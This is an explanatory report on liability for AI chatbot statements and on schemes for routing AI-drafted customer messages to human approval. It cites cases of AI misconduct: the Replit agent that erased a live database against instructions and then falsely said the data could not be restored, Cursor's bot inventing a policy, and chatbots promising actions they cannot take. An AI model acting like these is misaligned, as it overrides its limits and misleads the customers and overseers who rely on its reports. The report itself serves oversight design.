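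Companies have also won. In May 2025, a customer of the Dutch bank bunq wanted to stop a doubtful direct debit, and the bank's chatbot suggested several options, including moving her money into her savings account. She did so, then repeatedly ran into a limit of two withdrawals a month, and for more than two months could not use all of her money. She claimed €8,159.66. Kifid (2026), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, dismissed the claim because the chat log showed that the chatbot had mentioned, immediately after suggesting the transfer, that she had two withdrawals left that month. Kifid held that she bore the risk if she did not understand what that meant.

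That reasoning is compatible with *Moffatt*. Bunq's chatbot gave the qualification in the same conversation, whereas Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the page it linked to. The Hangzhou ruling on the 100,000-yuan promise is further from *Moffatt*, because the judges examined the provider's precautions. Liang explains that a provider in China must take reasonable measures towards accuracy but has no duty to guarantee correct answers. It is hard to know how Rivers would have treated similar evidence, since Air Canada gave him none.

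According to DLA Piper, no comparable case appears to have reached a decision in the United States. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants may still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault.

### Facts the company can no longer deny

Promissory estoppel, the bakery's possible defence over its late fee, depends on a promise, but *estoppel by representation* applies to statements of existing fact. If a company misstates a fact and a customer reasonably acts on the statement, a court may stop the company from later proving the truth if that would leave the customer worse off. Customers usually raise this estoppel as a defence to a demand for payment.

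Suppose the oven supplier emails the bakery, "Your account is fully paid", because its AI system has overlooked a £900 invoice. The bakery's owner, who is selling the business, shows the email to the buyer, settles the sale on the basis that there are no debts, and shares the proceeds with her partners. If the supplier finds the invoice six months later, estoppel may prevent it from collecting the £900. If she had just left the money in the bank, she would have lost nothing by believing the email, and would have to pay.

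English courts tend to protect people who rely on a mistaken statement only to the extent of their reliance. In *Scottish Equitable v Derby* (2001), an insurer overlooked benefits a customer had already taken, told him his pension fund was much larger than it was, and paid him about £172,000 too much. He had spent roughly £9,600 of it on a modestly better standard of living, and the Court of Appeal allowed the insurer to recover the rest.

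A wrong balance may cost little if the company corrects it the next day, but a great deal if the customer has had a year to spend the money. Reviewing factual statements after release is therefore useful. Checking a sample on Friday may catch a wrong balance before anyone acts on it, though it cannot undo an offer that a customer accepted on Tuesday.

### A balance that nobody disputes

Under the doctrine of *account stated*, an unchallenged statement of a balance can become evidence of an agreed debt. In the United States, a creditor generally has to show that the parties had earlier dealings, that it sent the customer a definite balance, and that the customer agreed to it. Keeping the statement for an unreasonably long time without objecting can count as agreement. The creditor can then sue for the balance without proving every invoice behind it.

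The doctrine doesn't require a person to have prepared the statement, so an AI-written account summary can qualify. Suppose the supplier's system posts a summary to the Ohio café's portal that reads "Balance due at 31 May: $2,150." The system has missed a $300 credit for a returned part, so the true balance is $1,850. The café's owner saves the summary and does nothing. In November the supplier sues for $2,150, relying on the summary and her five months of silence. She can still defeat the claim for the extra $300, but she now has to prove the mistake, which means finding the return receipt.

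A summary that understates the balance can hurt the supplier, because under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* an account stated is an admission by both parties. If the summary omits a $600 delivery and gives the balance as $1,250, the café may pay that sum and treat the matter as closed. When the supplier later asks for the $600, it has to explain why its own summary was wrong. A signed delivery note would probably be enough, unless the café has acted on the lower figure in a way that supports estoppel.

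A company that generates a new summary whenever a customer logs in may weaken the evidence that its formal statements used to provide. If the supplier's accounts department sends an invoice for $1,850 on 1 June and the AI system posts a balance of $1,250 on 3 June, the supplier can hardly argue that the café's silence meant agreement to the invoice, because it could also have meant agreement to the lower balance.

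An internal summary does not raise these issues, because the company has not sent it to the customer as a statement of what she owes. "Roughly $1,800, with one credit pending" is unlikely to count as such a statement either, since it leaves the balance open. A company can also write that the summary is for information and that the invoice states the amount due, though it will then struggle to use the summary against a customer who stays silent. English courts are slower to treat silence as agreement and usually look for some acknowledgement of the debt.

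### Opening hours and payment deadlines

Negligent misrepresentation and estoppel both require reasonable reliance, and whether reliance is reasonable depends heavily on where the customer reads the statement. Suppose a chatbot on the supplier's public website tells the bakery's owner that the showroom opens at nine, when it opens at ten, and she waits outside for an hour. The answer was general, she could easily have checked it by phone, and few people would expect the supplier to compensate her.

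Now suppose she logs in to her account and the supplier's assistant writes, "Hello Priya, your next payment is due on 28 May." The correct date is 21 May. She pays on the 27th, and the supplier charges her a late fee. Her reliance is much easier to defend, and her likely reaction, in the words of the commentary on Mondaq, is "they answered my question".

The commentary considers the login, the account access, which subjects the company invites questions about, and whether the chatbot cites documents or admits uncertainty. Connecting the assistant to account records may well make its answers more accurate, but it also gives customers better reason to trust the answers that are still wrong, so a lower error rate does not by itself justify lighter review.

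Personal answers are also harder to check. In the reply "Payment is due 30 days after delivery, so yours is due on 28 May", the first half may match the supplier's policy while the due date is wrong because someone entered the delivery date incorrectly. A reviewer who compares the reply only with the policy would approve it.

Context can weaken the customer's case too. If Priya had an invoice showing 21 May, a court might expect her, as a business owner, to notice the conflict. Rivers did not expect Moffatt to compare two parts of one website, but Moffatt was a consumer booking a flight on the day of a death. A judge might not excuse a company that ignored its own signed contract because of what a chatbot said.

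### A true answer to the wrong kind of message

Some failures involve no false statement. A bank customer types, "That $600 transfer was not mine." The chatbot replies, "I'm sorry to hear that. You can see all your recent transfers under Activity." A reviewer checking the reply for errors would pass it because everything in it is true. But the customer has disputed a transfer, and nobody at the bank has opened a case.

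In the United States, Regulation E governs how banks must handle errors in electronic transfers from consumer accounts. The process begins when the bank receives a notice that identifies the customer and the account and indicates why she believes there is an error. The notice can be spoken, though the bank may ask for written confirmation within ten business days. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days in most cases if it provisionally returns the money. If the chatbot's message never reaches the disputes team, the deadline may pass before anyone there knows about the transfer.

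Whether a chat message counts as notice depends on its content, the channel and what the bank has told its customers. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a bank may require customers to use a particular phone number or address only if it has reasonable procedures for directing them there when they try another route. A chatbot that only points customers to the transaction list does not direct them there. Federal law allows courts to triple a customer's damages in some cases where the bank neither returned the money provisionally nor investigated in good faith.

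Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, by contrast, a formal billing-error notice generally has to be in writing and reach the card issuer's designated address within 60 days of the first statement showing the error. A chat message may therefore not count. But if the chatbot replies, "I've opened a dispute for you," the customer may reasonably assume she has done enough and let the 60 days pass without sending the letter that would have protected her.

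Suppliers outside banking have the same problem. If the café tells the oven supplier's chatbot, "The Model 6 only bakes 90 loaves an hour," it may be giving the notice that section 2-607 of the UCC requires from a buyer who wants a remedy for a breach. If the café's owner writes, "That balance is wrong, we returned the part," she may be making the objection that prevents an account stated. The chatbot could answer the first message with accurate cleaning tips and the second with a correct link to the latest invoice, and the supplier's records might still not show that the café complained.

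Checking drafts for false statements and promises will not catch a reply that looks harmless but has consequences because of what the customer wrote. The company has to examine the incoming message as well.

### Fifteen minutes to reach a person

California has addressed part of the problem by requiring some businesses to let customers reach a human. According to National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*, AB 1609 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally, wherever they are based. The law also prohibits them from presenting a customer-service chatbot as human.

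According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a customer must be able to ask for a human agent through a simple feature during business hours. The company must make a good-faith effort either to connect her within 15 minutes or to give her an appointment within one business day. Once she is connected, it must try to keep each further wait to 15 minutes and the total to an hour. Requests by email, web form or voicemail do not start the 15-minute clock. A company meets the good-faith test if it has commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance, so one afternoon of long waits does not necessarily break the law.

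Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law gives customers no right to sue, but according to National Law Review, they may still try to base a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law on a violation. Business customers gain little because the law defines a customer as a natural person living in California. In the Netherlands, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP and ACM* (2025) sets out a similar expectation without the 15-minute limit. The data-protection and consumer regulators want organisations to always offer access to a human employee and to prevent "incorrect, evasive or misleading" chatbot answers.

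The California rule is weak, at least for missed notices, because the customer has to ask for an agent, and someone who thinks the chatbot has already logged her dispute has no reason to. Software pricing may also affect how often handoffs happen. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. That makes handoffs cheaper for Zendesk's clients, but Zendesk earns more when its AI finishes the conversation.

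### A policy that did not exist

In April 2025 a developer contacted Cursor, a startup that makes an AI coding tool. A support bot named Sam replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. Cursor had no such policy. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how the invented rule spread on Hacker News and Reddit before Michael Truell, a co-founder, corrected it on Reddit. He wrote that customers could use Cursor on multiple machines and blamed "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot".

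No lawsuit is known to have followed, and it is hard to see who would have brought one. The bot had offered the developer nothing a court could enforce, and anyone who believed it for a few hours had probably lost very little. The damage was to Cursor's reputation. Many developers work on more than one computer, and some users announced they were cancelling their subscriptions. The number who left is not publicly known.

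A company that reviews only generous statements, such as discounts, refunds and waivers, would not have reviewed Sam's reply, because the reply took something away. Wrong refusals can also be unlawful. If a shop's chatbot tells a consumer that she cannot return a faulty oven when the law gives her that right, the answer may be a misleading practice. The shop is also less likely to notice this mistake than a mistaken refund, since a customer who believes the refusal may keep the oven.

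## What tiering schemes have been published, and how do they work?

Consultancies, a cloud provider, AI developers and a government agency have published schemes for deciding which AI work a person should check. Most sort whole applications or the actions of AI agents into tiers. Few deal directly with the sentences a system writes, so a company that adopts one of these schemes has to decide for itself which tier covers a promise to waive a fee or an invented device limit.

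### Four lanes for applications

Mills and colleagues sort applications before launch. A team that wants to use AI fills in a short form on which each question relates to a particular risk. Software then routes the request according to how much damage a failure could do, whether the company has seen a similar use before, and whether it already has safeguards for it. The request ends up in one of four lanes:

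- *Self-service* is for common uses with low inherent risk. The team follows standard practice and can start within hours, and the company adds the project to its inventory of AI uses. The assistant that summarises internal meetings and drafts follow-up emails belongs here. This lane could take at least 75% of requests.
- *Trust but verify* is for higher risks that the company understands and has already learned to control. Reviewers concentrate on what has changed and finish within days. In BCG's example, a company extends an existing customer-service chatbot to a new product line and has it draft call summaries for staff. Up to 20% of requests may fall here.
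- *Strategic review* is for high or unfamiliar risks, such as an assistant that drafts credit memos for small-business loans. Specialists from several departments test the system and decide what safeguards it needs. BCG reserves this lane for 5% to 15% of requests.
- *Prohibited* uses, such as the agent that changes customers' account settings without approval, don't go ahead. BCG gives no share for them.

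The shares are a consultancy's estimates, and the article gives no client figures to support them. If self-service takes 75% of requests and strategic review takes 15%, only 10% remain for the lane between them. Mills and colleagues expect strategic review to take more requests at first and fewer as the company builds up proven safeguards.

In the self-service example, a follow-up email can still promise a client a discount, because confirming one doesn't change the lane. The call summaries in the chatbot example carry the same risk as the bakery's account summary, because the next employee to phone the customer may confirm a refund that nobody approved.

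Novelty is an awkward criterion for deciding how closely to review promises. A company's first AI email tool gets a close review because nobody there has run one before, and its tenth gets a quick one, but an email promising to hold a price for five years costs the company the same whichever tool drafted it. Experience justifies a lighter review if the company has learned how to stop such emails, but a lack of complaints so far is a poor reason for one.

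A company could close part of this gap by adding a question to the form about whether a customer could ever read what the tool writes. For the meeting assistant, the answer is yes as soon as a client attends. But the answer would also be yes for most drafting tools, so the self-service lane would probably hold far fewer than three-quarters of requests.

### Speaking for the company and committing it

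The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, separates an agent's authority to represent an organisation from its authority to make binding commitments, which it has only if the organisation explicitly grants it. BCG's lanes don't make this distinction. For example, the oven supplier's agent might be allowed to tell the bakery its balance but not to waive the late fee.

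The organisation records such limits in an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which covers one agent in one workflow. The profile classes the agent's possible actions and responses as permitted, conditional or prohibited. It also includes a register of *consequential events*, which are outputs with a significant effect inside or outside the organisation. The Forum's examples include legal and financial effects and customer-facing interactions.

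The register has six columns. The table below explains each one and fills it in with an invented entry for the oven supplier.

| Column | What the company records | Entry for a customer credit |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The event to control | Telling a customer that she will receive a credit, refund or fee waiver above £25, or entering one in the ledger |
| Reason for the consequence | Why an error would matter | The supplier loses the money, and the customer may pay less as soon as she reads the message |
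| Reversibility | Whether the company can undo the event | Finance can reverse a ledger entry but may be unable to take back the message |
| Required checkpoint | What must happen first | The system holds the message until someone compares it with finance's list of approved credits |
| Approver | Who decides | The credit controller on duty |
| Escalation path | Who decides if the approver is absent or unsure | The finance manager, after two working hours; the message stays unsent until she answers |

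Whether this entry protects the supplier depends on how the first column is worded. If it mentioned only ledger entries, the supplier could email the bakery about the £60 without triggering the checkpoint. The £25 limit leaves a smaller gap, because an agent could promise the same customer £20 three times.

A company that took the Forum's definition literally would need a checkpoint for every support reply, since each is a customer-facing interaction. For large volumes, the Forum accepts fixed software rules as checkpoints. It recommends that people concentrate on consequential events so that approval does not become routine.

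The Forum also limits an agent called by another agent to the permissions that both hold. If the supplier's refund agent may grant up to £100 but its summary agent may grant nothing, the summary agent cannot obtain a £60 waiver by calling the refund agent.

The distinction between representing and committing works better as an internal control than as a defence. Apparent authority does not depend on a profile that the bakery never sees, so the register helps only if it stops the email from being sent.

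### Sorting what an agent does

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), sorts agent actions by impact and reversibility. *Autonomous* actions are low-risk and reversible, and the agent carries them out alone. *Notify* actions are medium-risk, and the agent carries them out but an operator is notified. *Approve* actions are high-risk or irreversible, and require a person's explicit consent first.

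For messages to customers, the notify tier is a fast form of post-release review. If an operator sees straight away that an agent has mistakenly quoted the café $8,400, she may be able to withdraw the offer before the café accepts. The notification helps less in a live chat, where the customer can accept within seconds.

AWS puts an automated filter in front of the human reviewers. The filter checks the agent's output against rules the company has written and removes violations, so reviewers see mainly the ambiguous cases. But the filter can only apply rules that someone has thought of. For example, a rule against the word "guarantee" would not stop a promise such as "Late fee of £60 to be waived".

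When an action does need approval, the reviewer receives a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact, and a history of what the agent has done so far. For the bakery's email, the request might read:

- Action: email the bakery to say that the supplier will waive its £60 late fee.
- Reasoning: the call notes show that the customer asked for a waiver and that finance agreed.
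- Impact: £60.
- History: read the billing record, the order record and the call notes.

The reasoning is wrong because finance never agreed. A reviewer who read only the first three items would probably approve the email. The history gives her a reason to pause because it shows that the agent did not look at any finance records. A system log is more reliable here than the agent's explanation, which may repeat the error that produced the draft.

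OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* also uses three levels, but applies them to the tools an agent can use. Each tool is rated low, medium or high risk based on factors such as whether it can change data or only read it, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs, and how much money is involved. A high rating can make the system run extra checks before using the tool or pass the decision to a person. OpenAI recommends human oversight of sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, payments and order cancellations, until the company using the agent has more confidence in it. It also recommends handing over to a person when an agent fails too often, for instance if it still cannot understand what a customer wants after several attempts.

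These factors produce an odd result for the late fee. A tool that writes credits to the ledger would be rated high risk because it changes financial records. An email tool changes no records and moves no money, so a company could reasonably rate it medium. The agent would then need approval to enter the £60 waiver but not to tell the bakery about it. The company may also trust the agent more after a year of correct refunds and relax its oversight, although that record doesn't cover the promises in the agent's emails.

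Singapore's guidance gives more weight to emails. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched it in January 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls it the world's first governance framework designed specifically for AI agents. The May 2026 edition, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), leaves companies to set their own tiers but lists factors to consider. Some affect how much harm a failure does, such as access to sensitive data and the range of actions open to the agent. Others affect how likely a failure is, such as the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task.

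Reversibility is one of the factors that affect harm. IMDA recognises that an action can be hard to reverse because it creates an obligation, as when an agent enters into a contract or sale. It contrasts an agent that emails outsiders with one that schedules meetings and can easily correct a mistake. Its suggested points for human approval include sending communications and taking any action that may trigger liability.

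*Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, is stricter. It sorts an agent's actions into five tiers. Reading files is in the lowest tier and needs no approval, while deleting data is in the highest and requires two people or an emergency procedure. Sending email is in the fourth tier, along with publishing grades, and a person must approve the exact message.

A company with 2,000 drafts a day that applied this rule to all of them would again need 100 hours of review. IMDA's list is only a set of suggestions, so the company could require approval for only some messages. It would then need a way other than reversibility to recognise the risky ones, because neither an email with the correct balance nor one that waives a fee can be unsent.

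IMDA also gives an example of two agents in conflict. A support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. When a refund is blocked, the customer has already read the offer, so the company has to pay her or explain why it won't. Someone who watched only the payments would miss this and think the second agent had prevented a loss.

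### Tiers at an IT help desk

One case study in IMDA's framework describes a working scheme and includes figures. Dayos, a Singapore company that sells workplace automation, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an AI agent. The company scored every type of ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

About 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, fell into the lightest tier. The agent proposes a solution, and the employee who raised the ticket confirms it or objects, without an engineer taking part. A reviewer audits some of these tickets biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, an engineer must approve the agent's fix before the agent applies it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

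Before assigning a tier, Dayos scores whether a reviewer would realistically have the time and knowledge to judge the action. This is a sensible addition, because AWS and OpenAI classify an action by its risk and then call for a reviewer, even though no suitable one may be available.

However, the lightest tier would be dangerous in customer service. An employee who confirms that her new password works is checking the agent's solution, but a customer who agrees to a proposed refund isn't checking whether the agent should have offered it, and her acceptance may turn the offer into a contract. A company that copied Dayos's tiers for its support chatbot would need someone else to confirm anything the customer stands to gain from.

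The figures also come from a single company that sells the software, and they describe internal requests. Dayos can reverse a wrong access request without asking an outsider to give anything up, but a customer who has been promised £60 may refuse to give it up.

MSD, a pharmaceutical company, classifies applications mainly by how independently the agent acts. IMDA reports that MSD has five levels of agency. Applications at the lower levels go through a light process, those in the middle receive an impact assessment, and those at the top may need an architecture review and testing. A tool that drafts emails for employees to send has little independence, so it would probably receive light treatment at both MSD and BCG.

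### Anthropic's rules for advice and decisions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sorts uses by subject. Its *Usage Policy* applies to any business that uses its products and names eleven high-risk areas, including law, medicine, credit, insurance, housing and employment. In these areas, a qualified person must review Claude's recommendation before a company gives it to an individual as advice or uses it to make a decision about them. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for it. The company must also tell the individual that it used AI. Anthropic can warn, restrict or suspend users who break the rules. This version of the policy takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a third-party analysis.

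Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited an earlier version of these requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. The newer wording concerns advice to individuals and decisions about them.

Most account summaries and sales emails fall outside the high-risk requirements. The policy exempts internal drafting and summaries, business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual, and carrying out a decision that a person has already made. If finance had really approved the bakery's waiver, Claude could report it without this review. A separate rule requires all consumer-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, either at the start of a chat or in the interface.

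Some support replies are harder to classify. A chatbot that tells a consumer she has no legal right to return her oven is arguably advising an individual on her legal rights, which is a high-risk use. The policy treats an explanation of the law on returns as general information, but adding one sentence that applies the law to her could make the reply high-risk.

Anthropic requires less review for decisions that wholly favour the individual. Where the law permits, a company can use Claude to pay an insurance claim in full without prior human review, but a person must first review a reduced payment. Refund limits usually require review of large refunds instead, because they protect the company's money rather than the customer. To protect both, a company has to review large refunds and some refusals and restrictions, such as Cursor's invented device limit.

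### What makes an approval gate hold?

The easiest way to set up a gate is to write a rule such as "Never promise a refund without approval" in the system's instructions. It is also the weakest, because the model may not follow the rule. UT Austin gives the example of an AI coding agent on the Replit platform that erased a live database in July 2025. The agent's user, from the software-business network SaaStr, had repeatedly told it to make no changes, but it still had credentials that let it alter the database. The agent then wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data.

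Access controls prevent an action even if the model attempts it, which is why IMDA recommends them over instructions. AWS enforces its tiers at a gateway, software that checks each request before the agent can carry it out. The World Economic Forum expects every limit on an agent's authority to be backed by a technical control, and says no critical limit should depend only on oversight by another AI system.

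A gateway works best when the request has clearly labelled fields. It can compare the amount in a refund request with a £25 limit, but a simple rule cannot reliably find a promise in the body of an email. To avoid this problem, the supplier could replace the agent's general email tool with separate templates for balances, estimated dispatch dates and so on. Waivers would need their own template, and the gateway could hold those messages for approval. The agent could then answer fewer unusual questions, so staff would handle more of them.

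OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains how its software for building agents pauses for approval. The developer marks a tool as needing approval. If the model tries to use it, the run stops, saves its position and returns a list of pending requests. The developer's application must approve or reject each request before the run continues. In the sample code, which shows an agent cancelling an order, the program prints "Approval required" and approves the request on the next line. This demonstrates the mechanism, but if a developer copied the code unchanged, orders would be cancelled without anyone reviewing them.

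A check can also run in the wrong place or too late. OpenAI's *output guardrails*, which check text automatically, examine only the final output of a run. Suppose an agent emails the bakery about the waiver and then reports to an employee, "I have emailed the customer." The guardrail checks the report but not the email, which was sent through a tool earlier in the run, so the company needs a separate check on that tool. OpenAI also lets developers run some checks on the incoming message while the agent is working. This makes replies faster, but the agent may already have acted by the time a check fails.

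Even a real approval can apply to the wrong text, for example if a supervisor approves an email that waives £60 and someone then changes the figure to £90. UT Austin's solution is to attach the approval to a *digest*, a short code that a program calculates from the content. Changing a single character changes the code, so the system rejects the approval. In the lecture's example, an approval also expires after 15 minutes and works only once. The program rechecks the facts behind the decision before sending. If the bakery has since paid its whole balance, the supplier should not send an email that assumes it still owes money.

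The system also needs a rule for when nobody answers an approval request. AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. Under UT Austin's rule, a reviewer's absence never counts as permission. The obvious default for a customer message is to leave it unsent, but not replying can also do harm, particularly if the customer has disputed a transfer and a legal deadline is running. A short acknowledgement may be safer, provided it doesn't make another commitment, such as "We will resolve this by Friday".

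### Would any scheme catch the late fee?

The bakery's account summary is a useful test because the mistaken waiver was one short line in a routine internal note. The table compares how each scheme would treat such a promise.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Criteria | What happens in each tier | Could it catch the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mills and colleagues | Applications | Risk, novelty, readiness | Start without approval; quick review; specialist review; prohibited | No, because the lane is fixed before the summary exists |
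| World Economic Forum | Responses and actions of one agent in one workflow | Authority, consequences, reversibility | Permitted; conditional on a checkpoint; prohibited | Yes, if the register lists statements about credits and the system can detect them |
| AWS | Agent actions | Impact, reversibility | Act alone; act and notify; wait for approval | The tiers would not, but the filter could with a suitable rule |
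| OpenAI | Tools | Write access, reversibility, permissions, money | Ratings can trigger extra checks or human review | The ratings would not, but a separate check on the text could |
| IMDA | Agent uses and actions | Factors affecting harm and likelihood | The company sets the tiers and approval points | Only once an agent sends it, if the company requires approval for messages |
| Anthropic | Advice and decisions by subject | Possible effect on an individual | Human review and disclosure in high-risk areas | No, because internal summaries are exempt |
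| UT Austin | Effects of an agent's actions | Consequence, reversibility | From automatic to approval by two people | Only once an agent sends it, because a person must approve the exact email |

The schemes that could catch the waiver while it is still in the summary all depend on the supplier recognising the sentence as a promise. The World Economic Forum's scheme comes closest, because its definition of a consequential event includes outputs within the organisation. The supplier could add "Stating that a credit has been agreed" to its register and have the system check every such statement against finance's records. It would still have to write a rule, or train another model, to identify "Late fee of £60 to be waived" as such a statement.

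The approval rules from IMDA and UT Austin would apply later, when an agent tried to send the email. But in the bakery's case an employee sends the email herself, so the waiver reaches the bakery without an approval step unless the supplier also checks the messages its staff write.

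## How is a particular draft assigned to a tier?

To catch a line such as the bakery's false waiver, the oven supplier needs criteria that a person or program can apply to a sentence, and a rule for when those criteria conflict.

### Eight criteria

Each row below defines a criterion and gives two invented sentences that differ, as far as possible, only on that criterion.

| Criterion | What it measures | Lower risk | Higher risk |
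|---|---|---|---|
| Promise or report | Whether the sentence commits the company to anything | "Our engineers usually arrive within two days." | "Our engineer will arrive within two days." |
| Money at stake | What a mistake could cost | "We will credit £10 to your account." | "We will credit £1,000 to your account." |
| Reversibility | Whether a correction would put everyone back where they were | "We will collect your old oven on Friday and store it." | "We will collect your old oven on Friday and scrap it." |
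| Audience | Who will read the sentence | "Balance: £1,240", on an employee's screen | "Balance: £1,240", on the customer's portal |
| Tailoring | Whether the sentence applies to one recipient's circumstances | "The Model 6 fits through a standard kitchen door." | "The Model 6 fits through your kitchen door." |
| Regulated subject | Whether special rules govern the topic | "We can deliver the oven from Monday." | "We can insure the oven from Monday." |
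| Number of recipients | How many people will receive the same sentence | "The showroom is closed on Monday", to one customer | "The showroom is closed on Monday", to 8,000 customers |
| Support in the records | Whether the company's own records back the sentence up | "Finance approved your waiver", with an approval on file | "Finance approved your waiver", with no approval on file |

In the rows on audience, recipients and records, both sentences have the same wording. Software that reads only the draft cannot apply these criteria, because they also depend on where the draft is going and what the records contain.

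*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies chatbots that say they will do something later. It counts "I'll get back to you" as a commitment, but not "I can set reminders", which describes an ability, or "want me to draft it?", which asks for permission. Those distinctions suit a personal assistant, but a company would do well to count a statement of ability as a promise whenever the statement answers a request. If a customer asks for her money back and the supplier's chatbot replies "We can refund that", she will probably take it as a yes.

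The amount mentioned in a sentence is a poor guide to the money at stake. For example, "It bakes 120 loaves an hour" mentions no money, but could cost the supplier $1,900 in damages if it is false. A practical test of reversibility is whether a correction the next day would reach the customer before she spent the money or returned her hired oven.

Checking a sentence against the records means comparing the details, not just finding a document on the same subject. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) lists questions for comparing what an AI system has extracted from a contract with the contract itself. Has a "may" become a "shall"? Has a condition, an exception or a phrase such as "up to" disappeared? Does the contract give the figure, or did the model assume a common one? Has a notice period of 30 days become one month? The bakery's summary would have failed on the date for the seal, because the order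 system gave 14 May only as an estimate.

A promise about the future needs a supporting record that someone has arranged to keep it. Tang and colleagues gave four small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) 293 requests, such as asking for someone to call about a charge. When the models had no tools and no description of their own limits, 45.9% of their replies either promised something they could not do or claimed to have done something they had not. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies, though it was also the judge. A simple program can catch some of these failures by holding a message such as "A colleague will call you tomorrow" unless the system has opened a ticket in the same turn. The program would also need to check what the ticket says, because a ticket for the wrong customer doesn't support the promise.

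Some industries have their own criteria. For example, FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, gives them eight factors for choosing which messages to review.

### Adding up, worst case or decision tree

A *weighted score* gives each criterion some points and adds them up. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI models that classify text, uses such a rule to rank support tickets from 0 to 4. In one example, a customer wants to change the email address on her account. The ticket gets one point because she wants something done, one because she is angry and one because she is an enterprise customer. The same request from a calm customer with a small account would get one point.

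Scores of this kind are easy to explain, but low scores on several minor criteria can cancel out a high score on an important one. Suppose the oven supplier scores each draft from 0 to 3 on each of the eight criteria and sends any with 13 points or more to a reviewer. One draft tells a café that is about to buy an oven, "We will supply Model 6 spare parts at today's prices until 2036." Another, a mailing to 8,000 customers, says, "Insuring your oven costs £14 a month."

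| Criterion | Spare-parts promise | Insurance mailing |
|---|---|---|
| Promise or report | 3 | 0 |
| Money at stake | 3 | 1 |
| Reversibility | 3 | 1 |
| Audience | 3 | 3 |
| Tailoring | 0 | 3 |
| Regulated subject | 0 | 3 |
| Number of recipients | 0 | 3 |
| Support in the records | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 14 |

The mailing is rightly reviewed, but the promise to freeze prices for ten years goes out without review because it concerns one customer and an unregulated subject, and because the software counted the same sentence in an old brochure as support.

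The supplier could give promises more weight. But to guarantee that a serious promise reaches a reviewer, the points for that criterion alone would have to meet the threshold, and the other seven scores would then make no difference to such a draft.

Under the *worst criterion decides* rule, a draft goes into the highest tier that any one criterion requires. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) applies the same logic to rules that a company writes for its chatbot, such as "Do not give discounts". If the chatbot breaks one rule, it fails the check, even if it follows all the others. This approach would stop the spare-parts promise, but it fills the reviewers' queue quickly. If each of eight criteria independently put 10% of drafts in the top tier, 57% of all drafts would end up there (1 − 0.9⁸). Real criteria overlap, so the share would be lower, but each new criterion still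 adds drafts. If being a promise is enough to put a draft in the top tier, the approach also treats "We will send you a copy of the invoice" as severely as the ten-year price freeze.

A *decision tree* avoids that problem because the answer to one question can determine what the next one is. The supplier's tree might look like this:

1. Does a law or regulator require a person to review the draft? If so, that person reviews it.
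2. Does the draft promise something, or state that the company has agreed to something? If so, the system looks for a matching approval in the records. If there isn't one, it sends the draft to someone who may make that promise.
3. Will more than 100 customers receive the same text? If so, an employee checks it before the first copy goes out.
4. Does it state a fact about the customer's account? If so, a program compares it with the record and holds it if they differ.
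5. If none of these applies, the system releases the draft, and staff may check it later as part of a sample.

The order of the questions matters. If the tree began by releasing every internal draft, the bakery's false waiver would never reach the question about promises. A draft with two problems can also leave the tree before the second is caught. Tang and colleagues sort chatbot replies by the first rule that matches, so a reply that falsely claims to have set a reminder and also makes an impossible promise counts only as a false claim. That works for statistics, but a mailing that promises a refund to 8,000 people needs both an approver and a check of the mailing list. The supplier should therefore ask all the questions and carry out every check they call for.

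A tree used this way seems the best of the three methods for choosing the tier, because staff can see which answer sent a draft to review and argue about that answer. A weighted score is still useful for deciding which waiting drafts a reviewer should open first.

### One account summary, line by line

In another invented example, the oven supplier also sells an app that monitors its ovens. On 20 May, an AI system writes this summary for the employee who looks after a hotel's account: "Contract renews 1 September. Balance £2,400. Outage on 3 May resolved. Multi-site reports by June. 10% credit for outage."

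Suppose the supplier has three tiers. In the *light* tier, nobody checks the line before release. In the *check* tier, a person or program first compares the line with a record. In the *approve* tier, a named person first decides whether the company will say it.

| Line | What the records contain | Internal use | Release to the hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract renews 1 September | The contract renews unless the hotel gives 60 days' notice | Light | Check, and add the last day for notice, 3 July |
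| Balance £2,400 | The ledger has the same figure | Light | Check against the ledger just before release |
| Outage on 3 May resolved | The app works again, but engineers have not found the cause | Light | Check, and write "service restored" instead |
| Multi-site reports by June | The product team's notes give June as a target | Check, and label it a target | Approve (head of product) |
| 10% credit for outage | The hotel asked for a credit and nobody has decided | Check, and label it a request | Approve (whoever may grant the credit) |

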